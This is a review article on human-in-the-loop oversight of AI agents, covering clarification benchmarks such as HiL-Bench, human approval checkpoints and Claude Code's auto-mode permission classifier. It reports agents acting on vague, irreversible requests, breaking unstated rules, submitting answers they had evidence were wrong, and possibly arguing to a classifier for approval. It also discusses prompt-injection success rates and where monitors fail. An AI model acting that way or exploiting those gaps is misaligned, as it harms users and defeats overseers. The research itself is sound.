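Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks to test this, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They started from existing tasks that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then worked three to five gaps into each one, for a total of 1,131:

- Missing information (42%): a question asks for the number of "quick" pit stops, but nothing defines how quick that is.
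- Ambiguous requests (36%): a question asks about countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries those are.
- Contradictory information (22%): a question asks about northern California but names schools in southern California.

The annotators rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching the files or trying a common default value, such as three retries. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models almost never (5% at most) solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing information.

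Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking at it. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks its questions through a tool called `ask_human`. A language model plays the person and compares each question with a list of the details missing from the task. If the question asks about one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and each question can obtain only one missing detail.

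### How Ask-F1 scores the questions

An agent can fail this test by asking too little or too much. Ask-F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In Trinh and colleagues' example, a task has five gaps. An agent asks 50 questions and finds four of the gaps, so its recall is 80%. Only 8% of its questions were relevant, which gives

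$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = 0.145$$

or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two figures would be 44%, which would make asking 50 questions look much better than it is. An agent that found the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

Both agents would probably still fail the task, because a correct solution needs all five answers. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each of five gaps would find them all in 33% of attempts.

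### Results in April and December 2026

Trinh and colleagues published their first results in April 2026. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct, a measure called Pass@3.

| Model | Database tasks solved, with all answers given / when it had to ask | Software tasks solved, with all answers given / when it had to ask | Ask-F1, database / software |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
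| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 67% / 2% | 22% / 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 67% / 1% | 32% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 85% / 5% | 45% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 69% / 9% | 58% / 30% |

Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks with full information and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. They failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about one question per database task, although the average task had four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36% were relevant. In 8 of the 20 database failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

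Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT 6 Astra scored 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.00. The margins of error are about four to five points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

The ranking doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly Pass@3. The two lowest-scoring models in this comparison show why:

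| Model | Pass@3 in the paper | Ask-F1 in the paper | Score in the December ranking |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 28 | 4.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 34 | 9.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 43 | 35.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 44 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 53 | 39.67 |

Most of the scores are also exact multiples of 1/300, as they would be if each were the share of 300 tasks solved. The last three models score 10 to 15 points higher in the ranking than in the paper. Scale Labs' text beside the ranking still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. Comparing models within the December ranking is therefore safer than measuring progress from the April figures. Even within the ranking, the best score is twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

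Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so an agent that scores 80% could succeed on anywhere from 27% to 80% of its individual attempts. It also doesn't measure how many questions a model asks, so a model could have risen in the ranking by asking better questions or by asking many more. Since 200 of the 300 tasks are public, some developers may have trained their models on similar material.

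### The same instruction in two harnesses

The leaderboard runs nearly all models in SWE-agent, a research harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) gave the tasks to agents in commercial harnesses. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. The agents rarely used the harnesses' question tools, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation.

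The experimenters then added the `ask_human` tool and told the agent in strong terms that it must ask, that it would fail if it didn't, and that even an answer implied by the existing code wasn't good enough. Codex's success rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With the same wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average and reached a 12% success rate. Its best success rate with any instruction they tried was 15%.

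The two setups differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a developer can't copy an instruction from one agent to another and expect the same behaviour.

The instruction also suits HiL-Bench unusually well, because every task has gaps that the code can't fill. Given a complete request, an agent following the instruction might ask for facts it could find in the files. HiL-Bench has no complete requests among its scored tasks, so it can't measure how many needless questions the instruction would cause.

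### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point depending on the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for solving the task.

One version was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and each was then tested on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, although these gains were smaller.

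Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it couldn't resolve. The transfer supports this, but it would also occur if the model had learned only that these tasks always contain something worth asking about. The reward encourages that simpler lesson. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of the final point, or 0.55 in total, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. The improvement in precision shows that the model didn't simply ask more, but a test on requests with nothing missing would better distinguish the two explanations.

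Other training studies do include such requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards questions for the information they gain and separately reports how often the model asks about clear requests, which are false alarms. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

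### When an answer still helps

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by removing a fact from a task and supplying it at a set point during the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The goal is what the agent should produce, and the input is the data it should use.

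| When the agent got the missing fact | Goal, short tool-use tasks | Input, short tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. In code repair, even an answer at 90% was much better than no answer, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' own claim that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the difference between tool use and code repair makes sense, because an agent can often rewrite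 code but may not be able to undo tool calls.

In 100 sessions each, three models could choose when to ask for missing information, and they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Evidence from real projects also favours early questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Li and colleagues turned 100 of these jobs into tests in which an agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% after asking and 75% when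 it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% after asking.

These agents had instructions to clarify the important details, so the test measures how well they ask, not whether they would ask without being told. Even when the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the agent later described it incorrectly in 3% to 6% of cases.

HiL-Bench shows that an agent can also ask too early, before it has seen enough to know what is missing. The best time to ask is usually after it has explored the files or data and before it makes the first change that depends on the answer.

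### Gaps that agents don't notice

An agent is more likely to ask when it can see exactly what is missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, including deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly each request named its target. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, since they could list the candidates and ask which one the user meant. But they still guessed often. Among the runs where they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of those with a clearly named target but only 9% of those with the vaguest targets.

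The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared system and be irreversible. An agent that weighed the harm of an error against the inconvenience of a question would have stopped much more often in the second case. Ji and colleagues used small or older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer agents may be more careful.

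A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal because nothing in the request points to it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks with different pieces of information removed. When a restriction was left out, such as a ban on reading certain files, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. They asked so few questions that answering all of them would have raised the success rate from 0% to only an estimated 3%. When the goal was missing, answers would have raised the rate from 12.5% to an estimated 37%.

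No agent can ask about every rule that nobody has mentioned, so restrictions belong in the request or in the harness's own rules.

Even the best current models ask few questions when users leave out ordinary requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. In HiL-Bench, the system prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available, so high scores there may not carry over to everyday requests.

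### The cost of each question

Every question interrupts the user, and a needless one also wastes their time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this burden. Each question counts as one unit of effort, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A clear question about a shopper's unstated size might score 1.3, while an equally clear one about a price the agent could look up might score 2.1. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

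Agents in simulated customer service asked an average of 2.8 questions per session when the number was not limited. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13%, with little loss in the score. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of user burden, as any other model.

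A limit on how many questions an agent can ask can be dangerous if it also covers requests for permission to act. Zhang and colleagues' harness blocked further questions once an agent reached its limit, and the agent continued without asking. They exempted confirmations that company policy required, and developers who set a limit should also exempt confirmations for deletions and payments.

Asking for clarification can also expose an agent to prompt injection. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on OpenAI's o3 succeeded 34.0% of the time when the agent had to seek clarification, compared with 1.8% in ordinary work. The other nine models also became more vulnerable when they had to ask.

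### A person who always knows the answer

The simulated person in HiL-Bench is always available, answers at once and is never wrong. This makes the scores repeatable and lets Trinh and colleagues attribute a failure to the agent rather than to a confusing reply. But real colleagues may be on holiday, misread the question, give an outdated answer or not know.

Simulated users who converse more freely are still too helpful. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they cooperate more than real people, volunteer complete information early and rarely show real uncertainty. When the agent makes a mistake, they tend to adapt quietly instead of objecting. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

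*PersonaCUABench* gives some idea of how agents perform when answers are unreliable. In 9% of cases, the simulated user's answer conflicted with the actual task. Agents scored 0.14 on average in those cases and 0.29 in the others. They needed to notice that the answer didn't fit what they had already seen, and then check it or ask again. Good judgement about when to ask wouldn't have helped them.

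HiL-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can stop when nobody has the answer. If an agent asks which branches count as old and the user doesn't know, it should probably leave the branches alone. In HiL-Bench, the missing information is always available, so an agent that stops without finishing fails.

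## Do people catch dangerous actions at approval checkpoints?

An agent can ask for help only if it notices that it needs some, but at a checkpoint the harness pauses the agent before certain actions, however sure the agent is. A human reviewer must then notice the danger. In experiments from 2026, reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped. The experiments differed in who the reviewers were, what they could see and how rare the bad requests were.

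### How the harness pauses and resumes

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* are guides to two software frameworks for building agents. They describe nearly the same sequence:

1. The developer marks the tools whose calls need approval.
2. When the model requests a call, the harness checks it against those settings before running it.
3. If the call needs approval, the harness saves the agent's state and passes on the tool's name and arguments for a person to review.
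4. The person decides.
5. The harness reloads the saved state and continues. It runs an approved call, or tells the model that the person rejected it.

The settings can depend on a call's arguments as well as the tool. In one of OpenAI's examples, the harness pauses an email only if its subject mentions a refund. OpenAI lets the reviewer approve or reject a call and apply the decision to future calls. LangChain also lets the reviewer edit the arguments before the call runs, but warns that large edits may lead the model to repeat the action or do something unexpected.

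The saved state lets an approval wait for hours or days, but it records only the agent's progress, and the outside world can change during the wait. A branch that looked abandoned when the agent proposed deleting it on Friday may contain new work by the time someone approves the deletion on Monday. For slow approvals, the harness should check the target again before running the call.

Small programming mistakes can also defeat a checkpoint. In LangChain, a rule can check a call's arguments to decide whether it needs approval. The rule runs again when the agent resumes, and if the result differs from the first, the harness runs the call even if the reviewer rejected it. Developers must also decide what happens when no reviewer responds. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the harness refuse the action if the review times out.

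### Which actions need approval

OpenAI suggests pausing before actions with side effects, such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. For a coding agent, that could mean hundreds of pauses a day. Developers could require pauses for fewer actions by considering whether each action can be undone, how far its effects reach and how much harm it could do.

Anthropic combined these considerations in a scale for grading harm in past sessions. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Developers can apply the same reasoning before an action runs. For the branch cleanup, it might lead to these settings:

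| Proposed action | Can it be undone? | Who could it affect? | Setting |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| List the branches | Nothing changes | Nobody | Run |
| Delete a local branch whose work is already in the main branch | Easily | The user | Run and record |
| Delete a shared branch with unfinished work | Only if someone has a copy | Colleagues | Ask |
| Delete the main branch | Only if someone has a copy | The whole team | Block |

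Software practitioners seem to use similar criteria. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access.

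Limiting checkpoints to irreversible actions would make them rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls would pause about four times. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls from whatever context was visible.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which calls are irreversible. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to clear a project's old build files and rebuild it. What the command deletes depends on the project's own scripts, so the same text can be safe in one project and destructive in another. Neither a setting nor a person can distinguish the two cases from the command's text alone.

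### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

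Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's permission classifier.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

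| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People added little to the classifier. Testers blocked six (5%) of the 116 commands it allowed. If testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

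Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. People may stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and some of the decline could be because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

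The testers had no stake in the projects and may not have known which files or servers mattered. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer protecting their own company's database might catch far more, although people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't make people notice danger, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a project's owner would notice it.

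Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that the study favoured. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so the results include miss rates but not false-alarm rates. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic says the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that many users approve them reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

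An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch unwanted commands. If two reviewers each see 1,000 commands, 30 of them unwanted, one might reject exactly those 30 while the other rejects 30 at random and catches about one unwanted command on average. Both would have an approval rate of 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands should be rejected, as Anthropic did when it planted the unwanted commands itself.

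Other data from Anthropic suggest less careful review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Some rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python command, which lets the agent do almost anything. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the action had run under automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action.

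Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, possibly because of when and how they see each one. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the whole job in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. An individual command arrives in the middle of other work and may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous steps. People may therefore pay more attention to a few substantial reviews than to many small ones.

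The comparison has limits, though. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which isn't evidence that they can spot danger. A sound plan can also lead to a harmful command later. For example, a plan to delete merged branches is reasonable, but the pattern in the command may also match unmerged ones. Plan review therefore works best alongside checkpoints for the few commands that could do lasting damage.

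### Fewer prompts don't guarantee more care

If too many prompts were the only problem, people should make better decisions with fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and paperwork. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

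| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model for some actions, the person for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person. People in that group saw fewer prompts than people who made every decision themselves, but they did not block more of the unrequested actions.

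The third group did worst. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Yan can't explain the difference. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt they had done their part. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the third group.

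The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue to build up. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild. Even in the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. So the 59.6% isn't comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, where the command was clearly dangerous but much rarer.

### Watching instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new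 users.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. New users can also reject an action at a prompt, but users who have turned prompts off can only interrupt.

People don't appear to interrupt agents mainly to prevent harm. In 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five common reasons that Anthropic listed, though some corrections may have stopped one. Interrupting works well when an agent is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it comes too late if the agent has just deleted a database.

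Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It does this most on complex tasks, where it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

People are less involved in more complex work. Customers' agents had some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. All the data come from one company and end in early 2026, before auto mode became the default.

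### What developers say they approve

Surveys by independent researchers also find that many developers approve actions without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets such as passwords. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

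Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This gap could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code can't replace reviewing the actions, because the code may show no trace of a deleted folder or an exposed password. Only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

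Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong, so the finding doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

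Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

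Salerno and colleagues conclude that harnesses shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also conclude that approval prompts should let users reject an entire approach as well as a single action, because an agent that can't delete the branches with one command may try another.

### Do better review screens help?

A person can't catch a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file's name looks ordinary. The reviewer can spot the problem only if they know what went into the file.

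Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need by showing each of 80 volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
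| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. The last screen stated in one place what the file contained and where it would go, but it added no facts to those on the third. Reviewers did best with the last screen, but with only 20 people per screen, its advantage over the third could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

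The best screen took about twice as long as the plain prompt and led people to reject more safe requests. If its rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, reviewers would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests and about 140 of the safe ones, and the work would take more than nine hours. In practice, they would probably catch fewer unsafe requests, because people tend to pay less attention when danger is rare. A detailed screen is therefore better suited to a few important actions than to every command.

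A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed the entry, but the basket contained only two.

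For the last study, the researchers built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old screen, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The participants were checking answers, not approving actions, and 12 people are too few for precise estimates. Still, a developer who tests a new approval screen should measure how many bad actions people catch, because faster and more confident decisions may not be more accurate.

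### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when there is evidence against it. It differs from habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt because they have seen many like it. A habituated reviewer doesn't read the command, while a reviewer with automation bias may read it carefully but assume the agent had a good reason for it.

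The decline during Anthropic's test sessions looks more like habituation. The findings of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are closer to automation bias, because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Fewer prompts may reduce habituation, while automation bias calls for evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a record of what its commands did. Even such a record can mislead reviewers if the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false summaries, a test their own experiment didn't include.

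Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include certain systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop the system safely and stay aware of their own automation bias. A coding agent that cleans up branches would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would.

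As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and the experiments give little reason to think that requiring it would make oversight effective. Making overseers aware of the problem may not be enough either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't.

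## Can another model take the place of the human approver?

Another model can largely replace the human approver for routine work, and for many users it already has. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, where a permission classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and the classifier does much worse when a command looks ordinary and the only question is whether the user agreed to it.

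### One command through auto mode

Suppose the agent that is cleaning up old branches proposes a command to delete six of them from the server. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 sets out a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies normally decides:

1. The harness compares the command with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule runs it, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
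2. The harness runs most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can inspect those edits through version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The delete command matches no rule and is neither a read nor a file edit, so it reaches the classifier. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The harness runs any call the filter clears. If the filter flags a call, the model reads the same text again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most calls clear the filter, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

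The classifier's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and changing things that belong to other people. It also lists exceptions and gives rules for interpreting what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard the classifier should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

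### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages because the agent might use them to argue for the action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions enter the conversation through them. A separate detector scans tool results for such instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

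Anthropic also tested giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Under this design, the classifier can't check where the agent got its facts, because it doesn't see tool results. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. In the branch example, the branches' authors and dates were in a tool result, so the classifier can't determine whose branches they are.

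Anthropic has since restored some facts to the classifier's input. The harness now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. These facts come from the harness, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them.

### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic's March figures show what the second stage gained and lost:

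| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved the figure a long way. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how far. For an observed rate $\hat p = 9/52$, with $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

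$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = 0.196 \pm 0.102$$

So the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the second stage reviews only what the filter flagged. It can release dangerous calls but can't catch any that the filter missed.

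The interval accounts only for chance, and the true rate could be higher than 17% for two other reasons. The 52 cases leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, because each was an action that someone had refused or flagged. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and to choose what the classifier receives, and systems usually do better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones.

### Most blocks stop something harmless

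Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which ten are dangerous. At the March rates, the expected results are as follows:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Dangerous calls blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of all blocks that are false alarms | 99% | 83% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous call. About five in six of the remaining blocks are still false alarms, because harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, only about a third of the blocks would be false alarms.

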